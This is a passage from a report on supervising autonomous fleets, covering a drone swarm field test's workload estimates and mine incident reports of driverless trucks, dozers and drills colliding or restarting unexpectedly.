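Adams and colleagues estimated workload mainly from measurements of the supervisor's body. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Software divided workload into five parts (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical). Neural networks estimated every part except the visual one from these readings. The networks were trained on data from an earlier laboratory experiment in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft. Every five seconds, the software combined the five parts, weighted equally, into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

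The visual part is the main weakness. The headset had no eye tracker and could not be worn with the team's own eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value from a computer model of the one-aircraft task. Watching a hundred robots is largely visual work, and a fixed value cannot rise when the display gets crowded. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones.

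Other errors pushed the score up. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software can count as physical effort. On the visitors' day, the estimate for physical workload twice went above 60, although the supervisor was moving far too little to explain it. The supervisors' own ratings, collected about every ten minutes, were generally lower than the software's estimates. The overload threshold is therefore best read as a rough marker of difficult moments.

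#### When overload occurred

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in total. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the normal estimates alone.) Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts with data, and underload in none. The table leaves out four shifts in which the number of robots changed partway through or the paper's counts are inconsistent.

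| Shift | Real robots | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 13 November, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16 November, 10:00 (visitors) | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two supervisors) | 140 | 50 | 0% (one measured) |

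Overload did not rise consistently with the number of robots. The highest share came in a shift with only 26 robots, all simulated, which the team ran indoors because of rain. The other supervisor had no overload with the same number later that afternoon. Twelve shifts and two supervisors are too few to separate the effects of fleet size, supervisor and the day's events, but the paper's minute-by-minute account gives some idea of what the difficult moments had in common.

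The longest unbroken overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network that linked the robots had been failing repeatedly since early in the shift, and the team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated robots. The supervisor was trying to issue commands that kept running into system problems. On the visitors' day, 16% of estimates showed overload during the first 35 minutes, when the team was trying to keep as many robots as possible moving, compared with under 5% afterwards. But that day's longest spell, three minutes and 35 seconds, came after most of the visitors had left, when the supervisor was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many were disabled and how many drones needed new batteries.

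That spell is a good example of the reorientation that Cummings and Mitchell could not measure separately. The supervisor had lost track of the fleet as a whole and had to work out its state again, though nothing new had gone wrong with any particular robot.

#### Why acting in groups matters

One person could direct so many robots because the supervisor seldom had to deal with them individually. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, and the supervisor could start each part with a single signal. The opening plan on 16 November contained eight commands, each sending out several robots. For anything the plan didn't cover, the supervisor chose a task, such as surveying a building, and the software picked nearby robots with suitable equipment. The robots planned their own routes, tried to clear blockages themselves, and could swap places when a drone's battery ran low. Adams, quoted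 by Oregon State University, compared the supervisor to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

When a supervisor commands robots as a group, workload depends more on the number of commands than on the number of robots. One command starts every robot in the group, and adding another robot takes almost no extra time.

This advantage disappeared whenever the supervisors had to choose robots one by one. The software that assigned robots did not distinguish real ones from simulated ones, so in one shift a supervisor had to pick out only simulated drones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety spotters. That supervisor described feeling "red lined" when they couldn't rely on automatic selection. One of the two said that choosing individual vehicles left them "stuck in the mud", with no attention to spare for anything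 else. Delayed data was another problem. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept issuing commands, which the supervisor described as "flying blind".

Group commands are less useful for haul trucks and stacking cranes than for swarms. A mine supervisor can slow every truck on a wet ramp at once, but someone has to check individually on a truck that has stopped for a fallen rock. Even in a swarm, where summary displays such as heat maps can reduce workload, supervisors often need access to individual robots to diagnose faults. A mine also could not accept losing 300-tonne trucks the way the swarm's supervisor accepted losing drones. When drones costing about $750 each began falling out of the sky on a windy day, the supervisor recalled the rest of that model and continued the shift.

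In the final shift, two supervisors worked at the same time, with 140 real robots and 50 simulated ones. They divided their part of the site into east and west. One found the job easier than working alone, and that supervisor's estimated workload stayed in the normal range throughout. The other found it harder, partly because of the extra talking and partly because it wasn't always clear which of them had caused something near the boundary. Neither could see the other's commands until they were sent. The researchers recorded workload only for the supervisor who found the job easier, so it is unclear whether sharing reduced the total work or moved some of it to the other person.

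### From the laboratory to a twelve-hour shift

Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, who reviewed research on remote vehicle operation, want the debate to move from whether it can be done to "Under what conditions should we?" Experiments are well suited to part of that question. Researchers can vary the number of vessels or the time available, assign people to each condition at random, and show that the change caused a drop in performance. Accident reports can rarely show this, because too many things differ between a shift that ended in an accident and one that didn't.

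The numbers are harder to apply to a real control room. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that test results support claims about a system in use only as far as the test matches reality in the system itself, the conditions, the moments sampled and the measures. Most of the experiments here don't match real conditions closely. Participants might watch for half an hour and face several problems, whereas a mine supervisor works for twelve hours and may go many shifts without a serious fault.

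Handoffs can be far more frequent in experiments than in real fleets. Mutzenich and colleagues report that in 2019 Waymo's test cars in California handed control back to a person once every 13,182 miles on average, or about every 440 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. At that rate, one supervisor of 25 cars would need about 29 twelve-hour shifts to see 20 handoffs. Cummings and Mitchell fitted seven or 13 events into half an hour. People who come to a laboratory expecting trouble are likely to notice it sooner than a supervisor on a fifth quiet night in a row, so experiments may well underestimate real supervisors' reaction times.

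These studies also leave out most of the fatigue that supervisors experience, and none covers the last hours of a night shift. On the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the supervisor rated their fatigue at 18 on a 100-point scale, then at 67 about two hours later. The same supervisor said that they were physically tired near the end of shifts longer than three hours, and that sitting down would have helped.

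The choice of participants can bias results in either direction. Laboratories often recruit students, who may do worse than professionals because they don't know the machines. In the ferry experiment, neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall, so professional experience may matter less than expected in a short, unfamiliar task. Fort Campbell was closer to a best case because its two supervisors had spent four years helping to build the system they were using. A mine or port that hires and trains new supervisors would have no reason to expect the same results.

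## Mine incident reports: machines that stopped and then restarted

Unlike most of the experiments, mines have field workers. Several incident reports describe a driverless truck that stopped and then restarted, surprising people nearby who had acted as though it would stay still. In the best-documented case, two people were about to climb aboard when the truck restarted.

### A near miss in December 2019

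On 29 December 2019, part of the wireless network failed at an open-pit mine in Western Australia, and two driverless haul trucks stopped. Two field workers went to drive them away manually, but both trucks set off by themselves as the workers reached them. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), which the state regulator, WorkSafe WA, published 17 months later, lets readers compare what people believed at each step with what was true.

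| What happened | What people believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| A trailer providing wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped | Driverless trucks and ordinary vehicles had all lost communications | The two trucks were still connected, and had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communications |
| Two field workers went to recover the trucks | The trucks could not resume by themselves | The trucks were in exception mode, so they could |
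| Someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area | This was safe, because no truck there could resume | A safety bubble linked to those vehicles was holding the trucks |
| Someone deactivated the last disconnected vehicle while the field workers were moving to board | The field workers did not recognise exception mode | The bubble disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command |

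Each truck was set to sound its horn twice before moving forward. One field worker heard the horn, got into the cab and took control. The other worker moved aside, and the second truck drove past.

The staff's decisions made sense if the trucks really had lost communications. A truck that can't receive commands seems unlikely to start and therefore safe to board, and removing other vehicles from the system shouldn't affect it. WorkSafe WA doesn't explain why a vehicle that had lost contact would hold up a truck that hadn't. Most likely the software could no longer locate the vehicle, so it kept a bubble around the place where the vehicle might be. Deactivating the vehicle would then have removed the bubble and allowed the trucks to restart.

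Whoever deactivated that last vehicle therefore unknowingly handed control back to two trucks, which restarted without anyone deciding that they should.

The bubble was meant to protect vehicles, not the two people on foot, and the trucks could not detect that somebody was about to board. The field workers were safe only while the bubble stayed in place, and a colleague was removing it for unrelated reasons.

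The trucks' indicator lights showed exception mode, but the field workers didn't notice them. WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier communication problems may have desensitised the workers to the danger. That is plausible, because a crew has little reason to check a truck's lights if the many trucks it recovered after earlier network faults all stayed still.

The mistaken belief persisted after the shift. The regulator began its first summary, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce, by stating that the two trucks had lost communication. Even the 2021 report describes them as stopping under the protocol for lost communications, and corrects this only at the end of its account. Anyone who read only the first summary would have thought the incident was a simple network failure, and would not have learned that removing one vehicle from the system can start another.

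### When the network came back

Even if the staff had been right about the network, the trucks might not have been safe to approach, because a lost connection can return at any moment. A lost connection did return in August 2023 at an open-pit coal mine in Queensland. The regulator, the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate, describes the incident in its *Incident periodical* (2023) without naming the mine. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies it as Goonyella.

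Communications failed on a circuit where driverless trucks were hauling from a manually operated excavator. The field worker in the excavator rested the bucket on the ground and left the cab. While the worker was returning, communications came back, and a truck that had already lined up for loading began reversing towards the excavator. The worker couldn't move the boom out of the way in time, and the collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm. No one was injured.

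The truck was apparently continuing a manoeuvre from before the outage. Reversing towards the excavator had been reasonable when someone was at its controls, ready to load, but it was dangerous once that person was on the ground. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone checked before the truck moved.

After its description, the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asked other mines whether an alarm sounds before a restart, whether somebody has to speak to the people on the circuit first, and whether an excavator could detect that its seat is empty. These questions suggest what might have been missing at Goonyella, but they aren't findings. The trucks in Western Australia did sound an alarm before starting, but it gave the two field workers only enough time to get out of the way or into the cab.

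Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill, a safety representative of the Mining and Energy Union, called the incident a failure of safety systems. Both can be right, because a truck that resumes work when communications return may be doing what its manufacturer intended, while the mine has no procedure to make sure that everyone is back in their cab.

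The magazine could find no earlier collision in Australia between a driverless truck and an excavator. It also points out that mines usually keep driverless and manually operated machines apart, but excavators are an exception because no manufacturer has managed to automate loading. Trucks have to reverse towards an occupied excavator to collect each load, so a mine can't forbid that movement.

A similar restart may have caused a collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia on 11 February 2019, but the public evidence is weaker. A driverless truck reversed slowly into a parked driverless truck, with nobody nearby. The moving truck's back corner hit the other's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, which relays a report in *The West Australian*.

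Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", as Burton (2019) reported in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that something did fail, apparently involving a communications error between the truck and the control room. They quote a newspaper account in which the truck stopped when it lost communications. When the wi-fi returned, its laser sensors detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The researchers say the consequences could have been serious if someone had been sitting in a light vehicle behind the truck.

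If Gaines meant only that no component had broken, the company's statement and the newspaper's account could both be accurate. Even so, a truck that detected an obstacle and then drove into it does not seem to have been working properly, unless somebody had told it to go. None of these accounts explains what changed between the detection and the movement. The software may have lost track of the parked truck, which would be a machine fault, or a supervisor may have released the reversing truck without realising what was behind it, which would be a failed handoff.

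The regulator's one-sentence summary of the collision doesn't mention communications. The company investigated, and the regulator said it would review the internal report, but in 2024 Burgess-Limerick and colleagues were still relying on press reports for the sequence of events. Christmas Creek is therefore only a possible example of a truck restarting on an old command, and should carry less weight than the other two cases.

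### When a person took the wheel

The problem remains even with a driver in the cab, because the rest of the fleet must still be notified that the truck is moving. On 3 October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp in a Western Australian pit, and the mine set up a single lane so that other driverless trucks could get past. A worker then started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided.

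Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that a restarted truck takes some time to begin broadcasting its position. The driver could control the truck during that time, but the driverless trucks around it didn't have its current position. Nothing in the cab indicated the delay, and the driver couldn't see the truck coming up from behind. The restarted truck then entered the path of the second truck, which couldn't stop in time.

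Every part of the system worked as intended. The handoff from machine to person seemed finished to the driver as soon as the truck responded to the controls. The driver had no way of knowing that it wasn't finished for the fleet until the broadcasts began.

A person can also take control without meaning to. In June 2014, according to a summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, a check driver was riding in the cab of a driverless truck to calibrate it as it travelled along a haul road. The check driver appears to have switched the truck to manual mode by accident. Fifteen seconds later it mounted a windrow, a bank of earth like those that line haul roads. Nobody was injured, and the mine suspended the driverless fleet.

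During those 15 seconds the automation had given up control, and the only person who could steer didn't realise they now had to. At 40 km/h, the truck would have covered about 170 metres in that time. This mode error involved no stop or restart, so it resembles the other cases only in that someone was wrong about who was in control. It also shows that simply having a person on board offers little protection. The check driver was much closer to the truck than any supervisor in Perth would be, and still didn't notice the change in time.

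### Why the old command became dangerous

In the December 2019 and Goonyella cases, people treated a stop as a safe state, but the truck still had a task from before the stop and could resume it without anyone confirming that the way was clear. Christmas Creek fits this pattern if the newspaper's account is correct. The ramp collision fits only in part, because the worker deliberately restarted that truck. The outdated information there concerned the passing truck, whose route depended on the stopped truck staying where it was.

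| Case | Why the truck stopped | What ended the stop | What had changed in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, December 2019 | Other vehicles had lost communications | Someone deactivated the last of them | Two field workers had arrived to board |
| Goonyella, August 2023 | Communications outage | Communications returned | The field worker had left the excavator |
| Christmas Creek, February 2019 | Communications outage, according to the press | Unclear, but after wi-fi returned | Nothing reported |
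| Ramp, October 2018 | Not stated | A worker started it by hand | Other trucks were using a passing lane |

In three of the four cases, the stop changed what was happening around the truck. When a truck stands still for long enough, people come to recover it, others have time to leave their cabs, or the mine reroutes traffic around it. The command the truck received before stopping doesn't account for these changes. Resuming it may be safe after a ten-second pause for a passing grader but dangerous after an outage long enough for people to get out and walk.

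There is still a good reason for automatic restart, because driverless trucks often stop briefly and approving every restart would take a supervisor a lot of time. In the earlier example of one supervisor with 25 trucks, suppose that each truck stops once an hour for something that clears by itself, and that checking the scene and approving the restart takes 30 seconds. Approvals would then take 12.5 minutes an hour, or 21% of the supervisor's time. Calls for help already take 59%, so the supervisor would be busy about 80% of the time, above the 70% limit. A mine that required approval after every short pause, as the shuttle in Bryan, Texas, does, would probably need more supervisors.

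Hurried approvals might not help much either. A supervisor who approves hundreds of routine restarts in a shift could easily approve the wrong one, especially if the supervisor's map doesn't show field workers. In December 2019, two people were walking up to the trucks, and a request for confirmation would have prevented the near miss only if it had reached somebody who knew they were approaching.

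Stopping a driverless truck isn't always safe. A weekly list of incidents from the Government of British Columbia (2024) includes an empty driverless truck that lost communications, braked automatically and skidded down a ramp. In another entry, snow set off a fault in a truck's laser detection, and the truck braked and slid about 200 feet. If a mine responded to the restart problem by making its trucks stop more often, or stay stopped longer on a busy ramp, it could create other hazards.

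These accidents are difficult to foresee by looking for parts that might break. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues make this point about both the ramp collision and the near miss of December 2019, in which the systems worked as designed but feedback was missing or people misunderstood it. To identify the danger when the communications trailer fails, an analysis must cover the recovery, including who will walk where, what they will switch off, and what the trucks will do next. A conventional analysis might well end earlier, with the finding that the trucks stop and appear safe.

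### What the control room saw

The published reports give much more detail about what the trucks and field workers did than about what supervisors knew. WorkSafe WA doesn't state who gave the instruction to deactivate the vehicles, or whether that person knew how close the two field workers were to the trucks. It doesn't describe the supervisors' screens, the radio conversation, the number of other trucks that needed attention, or how long the trucks had been standing there. The account is mostly in the passive voice, so it isn't clear which decisions came from the control room.

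Without these details, we cannot tell what kind of handoff failure this was. The display may have made a truck in exception mode look the same as one that had lost communications, so even an attentive supervisor could have made the mistake. Or the display may have been clear, but the supervisor missed it while dealing with a network fault across the pit. Somebody in the control room may also have understood the trucks' mode, but the information never reached the two people on foot. That would be a failure of distributed situation awareness, which a better screen wouldn't have fixed.

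The report's direct causes focus on the last few moments. The field workers tried to board trucks that weren't under their control, and they didn't identify the mode. Both are true, but someone had sent them to recover trucks that everyone believed could not move. Checking the lights was the last chance to catch a mistake other people had made earlier. The contributory causes go somewhat further and include staff being able to override functions designed as critical safety controls. The report doesn't specify which override it means, but deactivating the vehicles seems most likely.

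Regulators sometimes include more detail, as WorkSafe Western Australia did in its report on the 2014 water-cart collision. It recorded the control room's command to the truck, so readers can trace the accident back to the unmarked turning loop. The 2021 report would have been considerably more useful to other control rooms if it had identified who deactivated the vehicles and from where.

More recent public reports tend to be shorter. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) describes in one sentence how a lubrication worker boarded a driverless haul truck "without the required protection" in the last full week of December 2025. It doesn't mention the truck's mode, what the protection was, or whether the truck moved. The incident could have been much like the one in December 2019, or it could have been a missed procedural step on a truck that was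 safely suspended.

In Chile, the union at the Escondida copper mine said a driverless truck had collided with a shovel on 25 August 2025, according to *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025). BHP, which runs the mine and is also a partner in Goonyella, said it was investigating internally. A truck hitting a loading machine resembles the Goonyella incident, but without the sequence of events we cannot know whether the Escondida truck had stopped and restarted.

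All four restart cases come from Australia, which probably reflects where regulators publish details more than where such accidents happen. Researchers for *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) looked for incident descriptions internationally and visited mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States, but they could obtain detailed descriptions only from Australian jurisdictions. None of this evidence comes from China, which now has most of the world's driverless haul trucks.

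Some of the missing information probably exists. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a Western Australian summary based on replays of a truck's movements at an intersection, including the permission line the truck was displaying. A mine that can replay this may also be able to reconstruct which trucks a supervisor's screen showed as stopped, which as disconnected, and what changed when somebody deactivated a vehicle. Publishing that reconstruction with the radio recordings would show whether the supervisor had the right information before the trucks moved.

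## Mine incident reports: running machines that nobody was watching or expecting

The trucks in the restart cases surprised people by starting to move. In other accidents, the machine had been working normally all along, but people nearby didn't know it was there or where it was about to go. The machine had detected no fault, so the control room had no alert to act on.

### The collision at Wilpinjong

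The fullest account of such an accident covers the dozer collision at Peabody Energy's Wilpinjong coal mine, near Mudgee in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator published a preliminary report, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), about a month after the collision. Its full report, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), followed in October, after a joint investigation by the mine, worker representatives and the regulator.

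The Wilpinjong mine used dozers to push away the earth and rock that covered the coal. Each dozer worked in its own lane, or slot. It pushed material forward, then reversed to the back of the slot, at the foot of a steep rock face, to start again. The dozers could run by themselves only inside an area that the mine had marked out in software. The area was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide and had 30 slots.

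The strip along the rock face where the dozers reversed needed regular clearing, so a manned excavator had to work in the same area. Normally the excavator worked in one half of the area while the dozers worked in the other, and then they swapped. As the excavator's driver cleared the strip, he piled the material into a long bank between himself and the slots, which was the only physical barrier between him and the dozers. The mine also had a rule that no manned machine should enter a slot a dozer was using.

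On 27 May 2019, three dozers were running and a fourth was in maintenance. A trainee supervised them from a trailer, with an experienced supervisor there as trainer. At the start of the shift, the excavator's driver could see a bank behind slot 16. By early afternoon, the bank no longer reached that slot. The investigators don't explain when or how the gap appeared. They counted at least five remote-controlled movements since 6.30 that morning, which they thought was unusually many. They judged the bank an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often.

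At about 10.30 that morning, a foreman who was inspecting the area with a mine examiner had sent the driver to build a different bank along the top of the rock face. The driver finished that job, refuelled and stopped to eat at about 12.30.

After the break, the driver talked through the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer. He said he would clear loose material from the rock face and then move south to dig behind the slots. Nobody mentioned where each dozer was. The driver believed that all three had moved to the southern end while he was eating. Two had, but dozer 2003 was still in slot 16, on his route south. The three of them probably had all the information they needed to prevent the collision, since the driver had described his route and the trainee and trainer could look up every dozer's position. Nobody checked the route against those positions.

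He started again at 1.30, working southwards between the rock face and the bank, with piled earth blocking his view of the dozers. Ten minutes later he passed the end of the bank and entered slot 16, facing away from the dozer, which had just finished a push and was reversing at about 7 km/h. The dozer hit the back of the excavator and shoved it about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the rock face. It kept reversing until its tracks had slipped for five seconds and the control system stopped it, about 14 seconds after first contact.

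The driver radioed for help as soon as the dozer hit his excavator, but he was on the wrong channel and there was other radio traffic. He had no other way to stop the dozer, and it had already stopped by the time he changed channels and reached the control room. He wasn't hurt, but the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder and he needed help to get out.

### What was on the supervisor's screens

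When a supervisor selected a dozer, the main screen showed views from its three forward-facing cameras and one rear-facing camera. A small side panel showed two views from each of the other dozers. The trainee had been watching dozer 2002, but switched to dozer 2010 when it paused and needed input, and began looking for the fault. At the moment of the collision, the main screen was showing dozer 2010, which had stopped about 50 metres away, and dozer 2003 appeared only in two small views on the side panel.

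The call for help had drawn the trainee's attention to the machine least likely to hurt anyone. A stopped dozer waiting for a person reduces the mine's production somewhat, but one that is still reversing can crush something. Supervisors who mainly answer calls will tend to spend their time on stationary machines.

A second person in the trailer didn't help. Neither report describes where the trainer was looking, but someone teaching fault tracing would probably be watching the same dozer as the trainee.

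Another screen could show the whole area from above. It carried the feed from the area cameras and the display of a Leica tracking system. But nobody had reset the cameras that day, and a damaged boom sensor had stopped the excavator's Leica equipment from working. The dozers used a separate Caterpillar tracking system, which the mine had never fitted to the excavator, so the excavator didn't appear on either tracking system.

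Both systems also protected the area's boundaries more than its interior. The Leica system sounded an alarm when a vehicle carrying its equipment crossed the outer boundary, and the Caterpillar system stopped any dozer that was about to leave. According to the full report, the excavator crossed neither boundary during the shift, although the preliminary report describes it re-entering the area after the break. If the full report is right, a working Leica sensor would have shown the supervisors where the excavator was but not set off an alarm.

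### Two readings of the same accident

The regulator's summary lists five main factors. Neither the dozers' control system nor the supervisor could see the excavator's location, the bank was missing, piled earth blocked the driver's view, the conversation after lunch didn't establish where the dozers were, and the mine had trained its workers inconsistently in the latest procedures. Garvin Burns, the chief inspector of mines, also stressed "poor sight lines and a breakdown in communications", according to the Newcastle Herald's *Reversing unmanned dozer and blind manned excavator in Wilpinjong coal mine crash*.

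The investigation also covered the mine's earlier decisions. Wilpinjong started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, increased to three in 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. Its risk assessment did not consider whether more dozers, moving more often, needed more protection. The assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible addition to the earth bank, but the mine decided it was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that stops nearby dozers automatically. The NSW Resources Regulator found no material breach of safety law, but warned mines against assuming that a safeguard is adequate because no accident has happened yet.

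Burgess-Limerick and colleagues at the University of Queensland put more weight on the display. They reproduce the camera pictures from just before the collision and conclude that the supervisor had the information, but not in a form that made the danger easy to notice. They write that people are very poor at watching for rare events, and call it "entirely understandable" that someone tracing a fault on one dozer missed what was about to happen to another.

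The two accounts seem to conflict over whether the supervisor could see the excavator, probably because the regulator is concerned with its position in the tracking systems and the researchers with the camera pictures. A mine following the regulator's account would first fix its barriers, tracking and briefings, while one following the researchers' account would start with the screen layout.

The regulator's explanation is the stronger one for this collision. At 7 km/h a dozer covers 20 metres in about ten seconds. In that time a supervisor would have had to look at the right small picture, recognise the excavator, select the dozer and override it. Glancing at each of the other two dozers for two seconds in every ten would take 40% of a supervisor's time and constantly interrupt any fault-finding. A better display could have enlarged or highlighted the dangerous view, but it would have needed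 a trigger, and neither tracking system had the excavator's position.

The researchers' interpretation is still useful because it makes the trainee's inexperience a poor explanation. An experienced supervisor in the same trailer didn't prevent the collision either. The interpretation also suggests that adding more small camera pictures would help little. But Burgess-Limerick and colleagues relied on the recorded screen and general research into vigilance, and did not test another layout, so we don't know how much a better display would have helped. The regulator's detailed findings also include the unreset area cameras and the screen they shared with the Leica system.

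### Faults that raise no call for help

A semi-autonomous dozer at Wilpinjong registers a fault when it fails to move as expected, which is a sensible way to detect a stuck dozer. Dozer 2003 did not register a fault until the excavator had blocked its way long enough to make its tracks slip, so the first alert came after the damage.

Haul trucks have a similar gap on wet roads, because they can't detect a slippery surface until they start to slide. On 25 July 2017 an empty driverless truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It braked to 9 km/h while staying in its lane, then left its programmed path, braked hard and slid into a bank. The sequence took nine seconds. The initial investigation suggested that someone had put too much water on the ramp, and engineers who analysed the truck's data found that it had "operated as designed". The supervisor could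 have slowed the truck in time only if someone on the ground had reported the wet ramp.

In both cases the machine correctly followed instructions that the conditions around it had made unsafe. Instructions can also be wrong from the start if the software's map doesn't match the ground.

### A road that existed only in software

One such mismatch caused the 2014 collision described in WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it happened at BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 August.

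The supervisor had sent the truck round a loop to bring it under an excavator's bucket. Somebody had released the loop in the control system before anyone had marked its intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for. The driver of an oncoming water cart realised where the truck was going too late to avoid it. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, couldn't stop in time. The collision significantly damaged the truck and left the water cart's driver with minor injuries.

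WorkSafe WA lists as a contributory cause that the driver was not fully aware of the truck's path. The driver had a screen for monitoring that path but little reason to check it at that spot, because nothing on the ground showed that trucks might turn there. The driver may also have had very little warning, if the turn appeared on the screen only after the supervisor issued the command.

The supervisor's command was valid in the software, and from the control room the loop may well have looked like any other road. The other contributory cause WorkSafe WA identified was that the mine's processes for planning and assigning roads were inadequate. They allowed a road to open to driverless trucks before drivers could recognise it as a road.

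A wrong boundary can also send a machine where nobody expects it. On 27 May 2018, somebody at a mine in Western Australia changed the software boundary of a driverless drill so that it could move to another part of its work area, but set the new boundary incorrectly. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were operating other drills. It raised no alarm, presumably because it was still inside its software boundary. Workers saw it coming up behind a manned drill and called the supervisor, who stopped it about 15 metres from that drill.

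The workers had time to call partly because drills move slowly. As far as the published summary shows, their message also got through on the first attempt. At Wilpinjong, by contrast, the excavator's driver was still trying to reach the control room when the dozer stopped.

At Jimblebar, a driver who took a light vehicle into a loading or dumping area had to lock the area in software to keep driverless trucks out. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote an analysis of incidents at the mine in which trucks entered areas that drivers had forgotten to lock, or where they hadn't pressed the button properly. The trucks couldn't distinguish an open area from one that a driver had meant to lock. Before the lock was introduced, people driving trucks had to notice that an area was closed, so the chance of human error had moved from the truck to the light vehicle.

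Underground mines usually keep everyone out of the tunnels where driverless loaders work. But Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report incidents in which someone activated machines in a closed-off area while people were still inside, at another working face. The area had several faces, and checking one would not have revealed anyone at the others.

### Screens that drivers misread or couldn't watch

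Truck drivers can make eye contact or agree over the radio who goes first, but they see a driverless truck's next move mainly as a permission line on their cab screens. Several incident summaries from Western Australia describe how this went wrong.

- In December 2014 the driver of a light vehicle was concentrating on the screen, which sat between the front seats and out of the normal line of sight. The vehicle's safety boundary crossed a truck's lane at a Y-shaped intersection, and the two stopped about four metres apart. The intersection itself breached the mine's traffic plan, and the mine was already rebuilding it.
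- In January 2015 another driver saw a truck's lights near an intersection and looked for its permission line, but couldn't find it and zoomed out. By then the truck was turning towards the vehicle. They stopped five to ten metres apart.
- In March 2016 the driver of a water cart saw a truck on the screen and decided that there was enough room to turn. The truck braked, its wheels locked, and the two collided.
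- In June 2019 a light tower dazzled the driver of a water cart at night. The driver used the map to find the driverless trucks but misread one truck's position, and stopped three metres from it.

These drivers made different mistakes. The driver in 2014 was looking at the right device but not watching the road. The driver in 2015 lost time zooming out on the display just when the truck was about to turn. The driver in 2016 knew the truck was there but misjudged the gap. A rule that drivers must check their screens more often might have helped someone who forgot to look, but it could have made the 2014 incident more likely.

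Truck paths near an excavator can change faster than drivers expect. At Jimblebar, the software could switch a truck lane from one side of an excavator to the other while dozers were cleaning up around it. Dozer drivers who weren't watching their displays found that a lane had appeared where they were working. The analysis quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick describes trucks that effectively "sneak up" on them. But a dozer driver has to watch the blade and can't also watch a screen continuously.

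A driver can also understand the screen and still rely too much on the truck. In January 2018 a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed less than ten metres in front of a driverless truck. The truck had shown that it was turning right, and it had to brake. The driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop than failed to notice it. They infer this from a short summary, without an interview, but the danger is real because a truck that brakes reliably on a dry road may slide on a wet one.

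### Which failures were whose

The published accounts allow a fairly clear division between the control room and the field, although at Wilpinjong both contributed.

| Case | Failures in the control room | Failures by field workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wilpinjong, 2019 | The trainee and trainer didn't mention the dozers' positions and didn't notice the excavator in the side pictures | The excavator's driver assumed that all the dozers were in the south, and entered an active slot |
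| Water cart, 2014 | The supervisor sent a truck round an unmarked loop, and nobody warned drivers | The driver didn't learn the truck's path from the screen |
| Drill boundary, 2018 | Somebody entered the wrong boundary, probably in the control room | None; workers caught the mistake |
| Unlocked areas, Jimblebar | None reported | Drivers forgot the lock or didn't engage it |
| In-vehicle screens, 2014–2019 | None reported | Drivers misread the screen, misjudged a gap or lost sight of the road |

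A more careful supervisor would not necessarily have avoided these failures. Missing the side pictures at Wilpinjong was close to inevitable during fault-finding. Leaving the dozers' positions out of the conversation after lunch was easier to avoid, because nobody was under time pressure and one question would have been enough. The water-cart supervisor could have warned drivers by radio, but only if the supervisor knew that the loop was unmarked. WorkSafe WA doesn't establish whether the supervisor knew.

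Some failures belong to neither group. Managers at Wilpinjong had rejected collision avoidance and relied on a bank of earth. Frequent dozer movements made the bank unreliable, and inspections missed the gap in it. Jimblebar's procedures allowed the loop to open too early.

As in the restart cases, the reports contain less information about supervisors than about field workers. Wilpinjong is the only one of these cases in which investigators published what was on the supervisor's screen, so "none reported" may only mean that nobody checked. In the January 2015 near miss, for example, a supervisor might have been able to see both vehicles converging on the intersection, but the summary doesn't mention the control room.

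## Incident and operating records from container terminals and warehouses

Container terminals and warehouses publish far less about their failures than mines do, largely because they keep people away from the machines. A driverless carrier or warehouse robot normally works in an exclusion zone, so a failure usually damages containers or delays deliveries, and the company rarely has to explain either in public. Western Australia's regulator publishes case summaries for mines, but few regulators publish similar summaries for ports or warehouses.

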